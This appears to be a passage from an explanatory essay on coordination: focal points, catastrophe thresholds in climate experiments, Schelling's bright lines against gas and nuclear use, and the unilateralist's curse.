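Suppose that the authority's scientists publish a report recommending 10. Pell should name 10 if it is more than 55 percent sure that Harrow will. It has good reason to be, since 10 is also the limit Harrow prefers. Harrow needs to be only 45 percent sure that Pell will name 10. If both follow the report, Pell gains £5 million, nearly twice what it could expect from guessing. But Pell also has a reason to hire its own scientists, and if they publish a report recommending 12 before Friday, the companies may again be unsure which limit to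 name.

| How they choose | Chance of a match | Harrow's average gain | Pell's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each guesses, as in the equilibrium above | 50% | £2.73 million | £2.73 million |
| Both follow the report | 100% | £6 million | £5 million |
| Both follow a public coin toss | 100% | £5.5 million | £5.5 million |
| Both name 11 | 100% | £5 million | £5 million |

Suppose the compromise of 11 would bring each company £5 million, so that neither prefers it to the other's favourite. It would then be like the equal option that 69 percent of people chose in Faillo's game. At that rate, two people would both choose it only 48 percent of the time, so it would still help if the authority named 11 publicly. If a limit of 11 would bring Pell only £4 million, the companies' situation would be closer to the version of the game in which hardly anyone chose the third option.

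On average, both companies do better with the coin toss than with 11, and the one that loses the toss still gains by naming the number that came up. The authority would have to toss the coin where both companies could see it and say beforehand which limit heads and tails each stood for. If the companies file a number every year, they could instead alternate between 10 and 12, and would need the authority's help only once, to settle whose limit comes first.

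## Catastrophe thresholds as points to coordinate on

Harrow and Pell needed somebody else to name a limit for them, but some dangers have a threshold that can serve as one. A fish stock may recover from any catch up to a certain size and collapse after a larger one. If both companies knew that size, they would have an obvious place to stop. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that a known threshold can also change the kind of game the parties are playing. Each party would otherwise gain by leaving prevention to the others, but when the threshold is known, each may do best by contributing its share, as long as the others contribute theirs.

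### When doing one's share pays

Suppose ten farms lie behind the same flood bank. A truckload of clay for the bank costs the farm that delivers it £100 and saves every farm £30 in minor flood damage. Each load saves the ten farms £300 in total, but saves the farm that delivers it only £30. The farms therefore face a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better to deliver nothing, whatever the others do.

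Now suppose the bank will also burst this winter, at a cost of £5,000 to each farm, unless the farms add 150 loads between them. If the other nine have delivered 15 loads each, the tenth can avoid the £5,000 loss by delivering the last 15 at a net cost of £70 a load, or £1,050. If the others deliver nothing, it would have to deliver all 150 loads at a net cost of £10,500, so it does better to accept the flood.

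In general, suppose there are n parties. Each unit costs c to the party that supplies it and is worth b to every party, and each party loses L if the total falls short of Q. An equal share is the best reply to everyone else's equal share when

L ≥ (c − b) × Q ÷ n

Supplying the whole total alone is worthwhile only if L is at least (c − b) × Q. When L is between these two values, everyone doing their share is an equilibrium, and so is everyone doing nothing. This is true of the farms if a burst would cost each of them between £1,050 and £10,500. If it would cost each only £800, they would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, because a farm would save £1,050 by delivering nothing, which is more than it would lose if the bank burst as a result.

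Unequal splits can be equilibria too, because one farm can deliver what another has held back. In a weakest-link game, nobody can make up for the lowest contribution. Each farm here would therefore like the others to do more than their share, though an equal split is the obvious focal point.

### A fund that half the groups filled

Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested a game of this kind in 2008. Six students each had €40, and in each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund without talking to one another. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, each risked losing everything, with a probability they knew in advance.

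| Chance of loss if the fund fell short | Kept if everyone gave €20 | Average kept if nobody gave | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups facing a 10 percent risk were right not to fill the fund, since they did better on average by taking the chance. The failures at 90 percent are harder to explain. If we treat the ten rounds as a single choice between giving €20 and giving nothing, a student needed to be only 11 percent sure that the other five would give their shares for giving to be the better choice on average.

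Barrett thinks these groups failed mainly because they couldn't talk. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that even minimal communication helped in a similar game.

A treaty could do more to keep players contributing. Suppose all six agree to give €20 each, and then one withdraws. In Barrett's analysis, the other five cut their total to €84, so the sixth must either supply the missing €36 or face the 90 percent risk. Either choice leaves it with €4 on average instead of €20, so it has no reason to withdraw. This assumes that the five can commit themselves before the sixth decides, and that the sixth would then pay.

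### Unknown damage and unknown thresholds

Real parties rarely know exactly where a threshold lies or how much harm crossing it would do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested these two kinds of uncertainty separately, with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, students proposed a group total and pledged how many chips they would buy themselves, but neither was binding.

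A student whose nine partners each bought 15 chips was €9.75 better off buying 15 than buying none. In other versions of the game, the loss was uncertain (€10 to €20), the threshold was uncertain (100 to 200 chips), or both were. A computerised spinning wheel determined the unknown values after everyone had chosen.

| Threshold | Loss | Average chips bought by a group | Groups that avoided the loss |
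|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When students knew the threshold, at least half of them bought exactly 15 chips, and 98 percent bought at least as many as they had pledged. In each of the two groups that failed, one person bought far fewer. When only the threshold was unknown, 82 percent bought fewer than they had pledged. Most of the students were risk averse, but this had no visible effect on their choices.

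Not knowing how large the loss would be did not hurt the students' coordination, because a group one chip short still suffered the whole loss. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the €5.25 a student could save by buying no chips.

When students don't know the threshold, their expected losses rise gradually with each missing chip instead of all at once. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each missing chip in that range raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which costs each student 15 cents on average. A student who holds back an expensive chip saves 95 cents, after subtracting the 5 cents it would have paid her. For the group, that chip is worth €2, because it saves ten people 15 cents each and pays them 5 cents each. The group should therefore buy all 200 chips, but each student gains by not buying the expensive ones.

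Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) reach a similar conclusion from a more general model in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* They find that the shape of the curve linking contributions to risk can strongly affect whether cooperation is feasible.

### How narrow the uncertainty must be

If the possible thresholds span W chips, a missing chip costs each student €15 ÷ W on average. This loss exceeds the 95 cents saved only if W is below 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges both narrower and wider than this.

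| Possible thresholds | Average cost to a student of one missing chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the loss. With ten groups in each row, the difference between the first two rows could be luck, but the drop after the second row is too large to be luck.

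Better science may therefore help little until it can locate the threshold very precisely. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 made students more likely to keep their pledges, but it didn't prevent catastrophe for any group. Barrett and Dannenberg also discuss research on early signs that a natural system is close to a tipping point. These signs can be false alarms or fail to appear, and they tend to come when little time is left to act.

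A larger disaster makes more uncertainty tolerable. If each student stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the limit on W would rise from 15.8 chips to 158, and full contributions would be an equilibrium even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

Adding parties has the opposite effect. Suppose there are n parties and the range of possible thresholds is a fraction u of the highest one. Once u × n is above 1, the loss to each party must be at least u × n times the net cost of its share. That minimum is twice the cost with ten parties and a range of 20 percent, and fifty times the cost with a hundred parties and a range of 50 percent.

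Uncertainty about the threshold also made caution more valuable. The best total for the group rose from 150 chips to 200, but the average total that groups bought fell from 151 to 77. The same problem can arise wherever nobody knows where the danger begins, as with advanced AI.

### Two degrees

Climate negotiators adopted their own threshold of 2°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures. *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces the number to the economist William Nordhaus. In the 1970s, he argued that warming of 2 or 3 degrees would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. He called his method "deeply unsatisfactory" and later forgot that he had suggested the figure. An international advisory group took it up in 1990, the European Union adopted it in 1996, and the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 referred to "the scientific view"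 that warming should stay below it.

Jaeger and Jaeger found no convincing evidence that 2°C marks a physical boundary. Some simulations suggested that an Atlantic current that warms Europe was safe up to about 2.5°C, while some research on sea levels implied that carbon dioxide was already above a safe level. Cost-benefit analysis didn't single out 2°C either. Nordhaus's later work put the best outcome at about 3.5°C, though other assumptions could justify 2°C.

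They concluded that 2°C is a focal point, like a speed limit of 50 km/h. Drivers need a common limit, and 50 stands out in a way that 47 and 53 don't. They also thought 2°C was a much better focal point than 1.5°C.

But as they acknowledge, the target doesn't specify what each country should do, the way a speed limit does for each driver. It sets only a total, so countries still argue about their shares. Ten identical students who needed 150 chips could easily see that each should buy 15, but countries differ in wealth and past emissions, so no division of the cuts is as obvious.

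The 2015 Paris Agreement added a second limit to the goal, which is now to keep warming well below 2°C while pursuing efforts to stay below 1.5°C (UN Environment Programme, *Emissions Gap Report 2025*). Small island states, which are especially exposed to rising seas, had pressed for the lower limit.

By October 2026, UNEP had concluded that the world will inevitably pass 1.5°C, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Even on the lowest path that UNEP now considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C before falling back. Countries have not pledged enough to follow that path:

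| Change in emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut needed for the lowest path | 18% | 45% |
| Cut if countries carry out their pledges in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. They grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4 percent fall in carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2026, partly because of the energy shock from the Iran conflict. It projects a rise in total carbon dioxide emissions, which include those from clearing land.

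The COP31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft for the November 2026 climate summit in Antalya, is more hopeful. It notes that some projections before the Paris Agreement put expected warming above 4°C, and that current national plans, if countries carry them out, imply about 2.6°C. It is hard to judge how much of this improvement is due to the targets, because solar and wind power have also grown faster than even optimistic forecasts. Countries at the summit did not agree on an overall pact. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the final proposal, which, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels.

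The gap between countries' goals and their pledges resembles the laboratory results. When only the threshold was unknown, groups that should have bought 200 chips proposed 166 on average, pledged 158 and bought 77. But uncertainty may not be the main reason countries fall short, because they also disagree about who should pay, and much of the benefit will go to people not yet born. Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes another experiment by Milinski's team, in which people cooperated less when the reward was weeks away and less still when it would go to future generations.

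When 1.5°C moved out of reach, UNEP changed the emissions path it uses to assess countries' pledges. According to the UNEP summary reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the most ambitious pledges would leave emissions in 2035 about 25 billion tonnes above the old path to 1.5°C. The excess over the new path is 16 billion tonnes. Governments need a goal they can still reach, but if the benchmark changes whenever they miss it, they have less to fear from missing it again.

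### Whether an agreed line can replace the real one

A known catastrophe threshold shows everyone where to stop, and crossing it even slightly does great harm. An agreed line such as 2°C can also show everyone where to stop, but a country that emits slightly more than its share makes the world only slightly warmer, so it still gains from the extra emissions.

The parties can add a penalty of their own. In the game with a threshold between 100 and 200 chips, suppose somebody could collect a fine of more than 80 cents for each chip a student fell short of 20. Each student would then do best by buying all 20 if the others did too. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay out. If losing that trade costs a country more than it would save by staying out, it will want to join as long as it expects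 the others to. Barrett jokingly suggests a doomsday machine that would set off a catastrophe once greenhouse gases reached a chosen level.

A line could also work without a penalty for crossing it if everyone mistook it for a real threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that this is why negotiators wanted the number to come from science, since a political number would not be credible. But restraint based on this mistake may not last once the world crosses the line and nothing dramatic happens.

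Harrow and Pell could create a sudden drop in their own gains by how they react to an extra boat. Suppose they have settled on 10 boats each, and nobody knows how many the bay's fish can withstand. They agree that if either company sends out an eleventh boat, neither will face any limit the following year. An extra boat then puts a year's gains from the limit at risk, even if it hardly adds to the danger to the fish. Each company can also count the other's boats, whereas nobody can tell from a thermometer which country caused the last tenth of a degree of warming.

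The difficulty comes after a breach. If Pell sends out an eleventh boat and the fish survive, Harrow may prefer a new limit of 11 to a year with no limit. Pell has little reason to keep the eleventh boat in the harbour if it expects Harrow to accept the new limit.

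## Complete bans, partial limits and precedent

Pell's eleventh boat is hard to respond to because eleven boats differ little from ten, just as 2.1°C of warming differs little from 2°C. Schelling thought that parties who cannot negotiate openly need a bright line, a limit that marks a difference in kind, so that everyone can recognize a breach.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

Schelling's example in *The Strategy of Conflict* is poison gas in the Second World War. The two sides might have limited gas to military targets, to defending forces or to attacks that followed a warning, and some of these rules might have been fairer than a complete ban. But each side could only guess which partial limit the other had in mind, whereas a complete ban required no guessing. Schelling points out that one failed attempt to settle on the same rule might have ended the chance of any limit.

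The European powers had also signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war. Schelling attributed their restraint to the threat of retaliation in kind, which enforced the protocol. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* (1966) reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he says that the protocol itself only gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to.

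Rivers and borders can be bright lines too. If an army retreats to a river, both sides can expect it to make a stand there, but if it retreats past the river, neither side can tell where it will stop. The line doesn't have to be hard to cross. In the Korean War of 1950–53, the thirty-eighth parallel, only a line on a map, became a focus for the stalemate. American aircraft did not bomb airbases in China. According to Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), Chinese bombers from Manchuria touched their wheels down at North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets so that their raids would count as coming from North Korea.

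People draw a similar line between sending equipment and sending soldiers. Schelling thought that one company of American infantry in an Israeli war would look like greater participation than $5 billion worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts.

He also proposed a test, much like his number puzzle. Each person writes down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like, and they all win a prize if their limits are identical. He predicted that people who chose simple limits, such as no use at all, would match others, while those who chose a maximum size or a list of permitted targets would match few others or none. He didn't claim that a limit people could match on would also hold in a war.

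### A scale from 0 to 10

Suppose two armies each decide every month how much gas to use, from 0 (none) to 10 (as much as they can). For each level an army goes up, it gains 1 point a month and its enemy loses 3. If both are at level 4, each is 8 points a month worse off than if neither used gas, and at level 10 each is 20 points worse off.

In any one month, an army does best at level 10 whatever its enemy does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. But if the war has no fixed end, each army can hold the other to a limit by threatening to go to level 10 permanently if the other breaks it. An army that breaks a limit of k by jumping to 10 gains 10 − k in the first month and then loses 2 × (10 − k) in every later month. The threat deters an army that values each month at more than a third of the month before. That fraction is the same for every limit from 0 to 9, so a limit of 4 is as stable against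 a jump to 10 as a limit of 0.

The enemy may miss small breaches or decide that they aren't worth a fight. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, and before long the parent is telling the child not to swim out of sight.

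Suppose the limit is 4 and one army goes to 5. It gains 1 point a month if the enemy doesn't respond, but loses 2 if the enemy matches it and both stay at 5. So the breach is worthwhile if the chance of the enemy matching it is below one in three. After six such steps, both armies are at level 10, even though no single step seemed serious enough to justify ending the limit.

Now suppose the limit is 0 and both armies believe that once either uses any gas, they will end up at level 10. An army that goes to level 1 still gains 1 point if the enemy doesn't retaliate, but loses 20 points if the enemy does. The table shows how likely retaliation must be to deter a one-step breach.

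| | If both expect to settle one level up | If both expect to end up at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0 | 33% | 5% |
| Limit of 4 | 33% | 8% |

The columns differ far more than the rows. Armies keep to a limit because they believe no other limit will hold once it is broken, and this belief is easier to share when the limit is 0. If that limit is broken, level 1 is no more obvious a stopping place than level 2 or level 3. Under a partial limit, armies already use some gas, so they have less reason to see using a little more as the end of all restraint.

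This also partly solves Harrow's problem, which was that it would rather accept a new limit than carry out its threat. Like Harrow, an army attacked with a little gas might prefer a limit of 1 to a limit of 10. But if it doesn't expect the enemy to stop at 1, its best response is to go to 10 itself, so it needs no special resolve to carry out its threat.

### Holding a line against oneself

A person can face the same problem with her later selves. The blogger Scott Alexander calls the solution a "Schelling fence". He imagines offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to commit murder. Gandhi might decide to take five, since he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. But after five pills, he would be slightly less peaceful than when he planned to stop there. If each version of him is willing to give up another 5 percent, he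 ends up a murderer. Alexander suggests Gandhi could hand his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth pill.

Gandhi needs the friend because nothing makes five pills an obvious place to stop. Alexander's other example relies on salience alone. A man playing a computer game wants to be in bed by midnight because he has to work in the morning. At midnight he is tempted to play for ten more minutes, and at 12:10 he is tempted again. If he has chosen midnight in advance, he can tell himself that the real choice is between stopping now and playing all night, which is harder to believe about a limit of 12:10.

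The trick depends on that belief. If he once plays until 12:10 and then goes to bed, he learns that he lost only ten minutes of sleep by breaking the rule, and he will be less likely to stop at midnight the next evening.

Alexander also applies the idea to groups. He imagines a country where 49 percent of people are atheists who hate religion and the rest are split among 51 faiths of 1 percent each. If the believers let the government ban three faiths they dislike, the atheists will outnumber the remaining believers 49 to 48. The believers would be safer if they defended every faith without asking which ones deserved it. But one exception doesn't always lead to more, because a familiar exception can become a new limit that people defend. Alexander notes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years while otherwise protecting free speech.

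### How nuclear weapons became different

Schelling argues in his lecture that nuclear weapons are different because there is a powerful tradition that they are different. Their power is the more obvious difference, but by about 1960, he says, engineers could make nuclear weapons with a smaller yield than the largest conventional explosives. Some military planners thought the taboo shouldn't apply to these smaller weapons, but it did. There is no expectation that armies will use nuclear weapons whenever they would help, as there is with bows and arrows.

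John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, called the distinction between nuclear and other weapons "false" in 1953 and wanted to remove the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Later that year, Eisenhower approved a policy of treating them as just as available as other munitions. In 1955 he said he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Schelling doubts that either statement could have changed much, because a tacit convention exists in people's minds and cannot be cancelled like a treaty.

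In 1964, President Lyndon Johnson said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and spoke of 19 "peril-filled years" in which no nation had used one against another. Schelling took this to mean that the nuclear states had built up an investment. Each war fought without nuclear weapons gave people more reason to expect restraint in the next, so the first country to use one would destroy a stronger expectation.

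The Soviet Union added to this investment. Throughout the 1960s, it officially rejected the possibility of a non-nuclear war in Europe, but it also spent heavily on aircraft that could carry conventional bombs. That capability would have been useless in any war that was bound to become nuclear.

### Three other explanations

States may have held back from using nuclear weapons for other reasons. They may have feared retaliation, found other weapons just as useful, or believed that using nuclear weapons is wrong. These explanations are easiest to tell apart when a state could use a small nuclear weapon against warships far from any civilians, and the enemy has no nuclear weapons.

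| Explanation | Would a state hold back here? | What would happen after one such attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Only if the enemy has a nuclear-armed ally | Little change |
| Military usefulness | Only if other weapons work as well | Others copy it if it worked |
| Moral taboo | Yes | Revulsion might strengthen the taboo |
| Convention | Yes | Others expect less restraint in the next war |

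In all of Schelling's cases, the possible targets had no nuclear weapons. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, nor did Britain in the Falklands or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, where it lost. In a newspaper article, Schelling (2005) adds that Egyptian troops who had crossed the Suez Canal in 1973 were "perfect targets" for Israel, because there were no civilians nearby.

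The potential targets could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons themselves, but the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949, backed North Korea, North Vietnam and Egypt and could have retaliated for them. Argentina had no such protector, so the Falklands war is the clearest case where deterrence does not explain why nuclear weapons weren't used. But Britain won that war with conventional weapons, as Israel did in 1973, and guerrillas scattered through the Afghan mountains are poor targets for a nuclear bomb. The limited military usefulness of nuclear weapons therefore explains more of the restraint than Schelling allows.

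The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that moral constraints mattered even in the Korean War. Many in Eisenhower's administration believed that atomic weapons could halt the Chinese, but Eisenhower held back because he worried about public reactions at home and abroad. One official said that atomic bombing might achieve the same military results as conventional bombing but affect world opinion very differently.

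Officials can worry about setting a precedent without thinking nuclear weapons wrong. Dulles thought the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons made no sense but still had to deal with it, as the convention account would predict. But that account also doesn't explain the early cases well. Schelling couldn't recall anyone in the American government of 1950 worrying much that using the bomb would spoil the chance of a tradition of non-use. Fear of setting a precedent can explain restraint in 1970 better than in 1950, when there was hardly any precedent to protect. The nuclear politics scholars Scott Sagan and T. V. Paul take a position close to Schelling's and prefer to call non-use a "tradition".

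### What the public would accept

If there is a moral taboo against nuclear weapons, ordinary people should reject them even when they would be useful. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this by asking Americans about an imaginary strike on al-Qaeda. All else being equal, people preferred conventional weapons, but they would support a nuclear strike if it was more likely to work. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness.

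In a 2017 study by Sagan and Valentino about a hypothetical war with Iran, 60 percent of Americans surveyed said they would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers. Related surveys in Britain, France and Israel found that people would support using nuclear weapons when they were more effective than conventional ones, though support fell as civilian deaths rose.

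In survey experiments in the United States and India, people's support for nuclear use was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the attack than when their own country did, according to an article by the experimenter in Lawfare. Support ranged from 37 to 54 percent, and none of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons. By contrast, an American strategy paper of 1950, quoted in Schwartz (2024), predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union while proportionately more people abroad would doubt that it was just.

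Other studies found more resistance. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment with added questions about ethics and law, and found that norms against targeting civilians significantly constrained opinion. A study summarised in World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* found that vivid information about the effects of a strike made Americans less willing to support one, but still described the taboo, if there is one, as fragile. Polling reported on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money found that American troops and veterans were about as likely as the general public to consider nuclear attacks on populated areas unlawful.

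The result closest to a bright line comes from Russia, where Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that people would not support even a demonstration nuclear explosion in an unpopulated area. Concern for civilians can't easily explain this, because there would be none to harm.

These surveys are good evidence against a deep moral taboo among Americans, but weaker evidence against a convention, because they ask people to judge a single strike, not to predict what other countries would do in the next war. Someone could think a strike was justified in itself and still refuse to order it for fear of ending the tradition. But a president who expects voters to approve has one less reason to hold back.

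### Whether a broken line can mend

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling expected that a single use of nuclear weapons in a limited war would discredit the limit "for all time". By 2005 he was less certain. He thought the horror of Hiroshima might repeat itself and strengthen the taboo, or the weapons might prove so effective that people came to see them as a blessing.

No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but states have broken the rule against chemical weapons several times. A declaration signed at The Hague in 1899 banned projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. The escalation began in 1914, when France used tear gas, a milder agent. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders, which the ban on projectiles didn't cover, and by 1917 the armies were using mustard gas.

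The line against gas did recover, since the main armies in Europe did not use gas against each other in the next world war. But Italy had used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used gas in China, and neither victim could reply in kind. Nazi Germany did not use gas on the battlefield but murdered people with it in its death camps. Fear of retaliation therefore seems to explain the restraint over gas better than it explains the restraint over nuclear weapons. This makes gas, Schelling's best-known example of a focal point, weaker evidence for focal points than nuclear weapons are.

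Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and in 1988 it killed thousands of people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. In 1993, governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making and storing these weapons as well as using them. Nearly every country has now joined. Syria joined in 2013, after sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened to attack. It gave up the stocks it declared, but its forces later used sarin again. They also used chlorine, which has so many industrial uses that no treaty could ban countries from keeping it.

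The breaches didn't turn gas into an ordinary weapon, but the recovery didn't protect everyone. A nuclear breach could turn out worse. Gas is not much use against troops with masks and protective suits, so few armies have a strong reason to copy a country that uses it. If a country won a battle with few losses by using a small nuclear weapon, other armies would have a much stronger reason to copy it.

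### What a bright line costs

A line that is easy to recognise usually forbids some things that would do little harm. The neutron bomb kills with radiation and does less damage to buildings. Its opponents in the 1960s and 1970s argued that commanders would be tempted to use it, and that this would blur the boundary between nuclear and conventional weapons. People objected for similar reasons to digging canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. Schelling recalls a proposal from the 1970s to make electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Every arms controller and energy analyst he knew of rejected it, apparently without feeling a need to say why.

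More accurate weapons have increased the drawbacks of a complete line against nuclear use. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people if it used the main American land-based missile, but perhaps as few as 700 if it used low-yield precision weapons. A rule based on protecting civilians would treat these attacks very differently, whereas the line against nuclear use forbids both. It also permits a conventional bomb more powerful than the smallest nuclear one.

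The example of the two armies can help show when this trade-off is worthwhile. Suppose the first four steps on the scale are smoke, which hides an army's own troops and does the enemy no harm. Each step still gives the user 1 point, but only the steps above 4 take 3 points from the enemy. Each army would now gain 4 points from a limit of 4 and nothing from a limit of 0. If either limit fails, both armies go to level 10 and each loses 8 points.

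Let r be the chance that a complete ban would hold and q the chance that the limit of 4 would. The partial limit is better on average when

4q − 8(1 − q) > −8(1 − r)

which simplifies to q > 2r ÷ 3. If the ban has a 90 percent chance of holding, the armies should allow smoke only if the limit of 4 has more than a 60 percent chance. The greater the damage from unrestricted gas, the closer q must be to r.

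A bright line can also keep a poor rule in place. Schelling warned that the only limit both sides can find may be unfair to one of them or needlessly inconvenient for both. If the armies have settled on a complete ban and later learn that smoke is harmless, neither can safely be the first to use it, because the other may see a white cloud and conclude that the ban is over. They would first have to agree openly on an exception that differs in kind from what they still forbid. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such an exception for tear gas, which police may use on a crowd in their own country but soldiers may not use as a method of warfare.

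## Holding back as the default when anyone can act alone

An army that uses gas despite a ban usually knows it is breaking the limit and expects to gain, but people can also break a group's restraint while trying to help everyone. In 1859, many landowners in Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, to decide that a few would do little harm. He imported a dozen or two from England, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

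In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people share a goal, any one of them can take a step that affects them all, and each relies on her own judgement of whether the step is good. The most optimistic person then decides for everyone. The harm is greatest when nobody can reverse the step.

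### One mistake among ten

Suppose ten laboratories have each bred the same altered mosquito. It passes a new gene to nearly all its offspring, so a single release would spread the gene through the wild population. Each laboratory wants to release it only if that would do more good than harm, and each has a 10 percent chance of getting this wrong. If a release would be harmful, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 percent.

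The essay *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* uses the same numbers for ten campaign groups. It calculates that if more careful checking cut each group's error rate to 3 percent, the chance of avoiding the mistake would rise from 35 to 74 percent.

In Bostrom and colleagues' own model, the error rate depends on how harmful the step is. Write V for its true value, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. Each of N agents sees V plus a random error of her own, and acts if the total is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x, the chance that somebody acts is

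1 − F(−V)ᴺ

The table applies this formula to errors that follow a bell curve. It measures the harm in typical errors (standard deviations).

| Harm from the step | 1 agent | 5 agents | 20 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 84% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 2% | 11% | 37% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% | 13% |

None of these agents is selfish, and their estimates are right on average. But any one of them can act alone, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate. As a group grows, the highest of its members' independent estimates tends to move further from the truth, even though the average tends to become more accurate. Auctions have the same problem when bidders can only guess what an item is worth, because the winner is often the one who overestimated it most.

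### Three ways to defer

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to do this: deliberation, rational adjustment and deference.

Deliberation means the laboratories share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. But they may not know who else has the mosquito, and they may still disagree afterwards. Sharing can also be dangerous. For example, scientists who stumble on a way to make a virus spread through the air can't safely consult everyone else who might discover it.

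With rational adjustment, a laboratory corrects its judgement without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if the other nine hold back, so it should ask what it would believe if they did. Suppose that, before anyone studied it, a release was as likely to be good as harmful. If one laboratory favours the release and the other nine have all judged it harmful, the odds that it is harmful are 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1.

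But if all ten laboratories reason like this, none of them will release the mosquito, whatever its data show. A laboratory then can't learn anything about the others' views from their inaction. If it favours release, it is again 90 percent sure that it is right, so it should go ahead. If all the laboratories follow the same strategy, and a harmful release is as bad as a missed good one, the only equilibrium is for each one that favours release to go ahead with 26 percent probability.

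In the model with noisy estimates, agents adjust by setting a higher threshold for acting. If good and bad steps are equally common and their values vary about as much as the errors do, each of two agents should act only when her estimate is above 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1.

Bostrom and colleagues agree with critics that rational agents would correct for the unilateralist's curse, but doubt that many people can do so in practice. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) supports their doubt. In its eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers, people usually acted alone too often.

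In one game, a prize is in box A or box B. Each member of a group has a private clue of known reliability, and the group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. In *Unilateralist*, a simulation of this game, Baldava gives approximate formulas for what players did and what they should have done. In a group of three playing for a cent, a player should insist on B only if her clue is at least 75 percent reliable, and players' actual threshold was about 76 percent. In a group of fifty, the threshold should be 97 percent, but players' actual threshold rose only to 77 percent.

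Lewis and colleagues also found that people dislike being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes stopped them from acting. This reluctance reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

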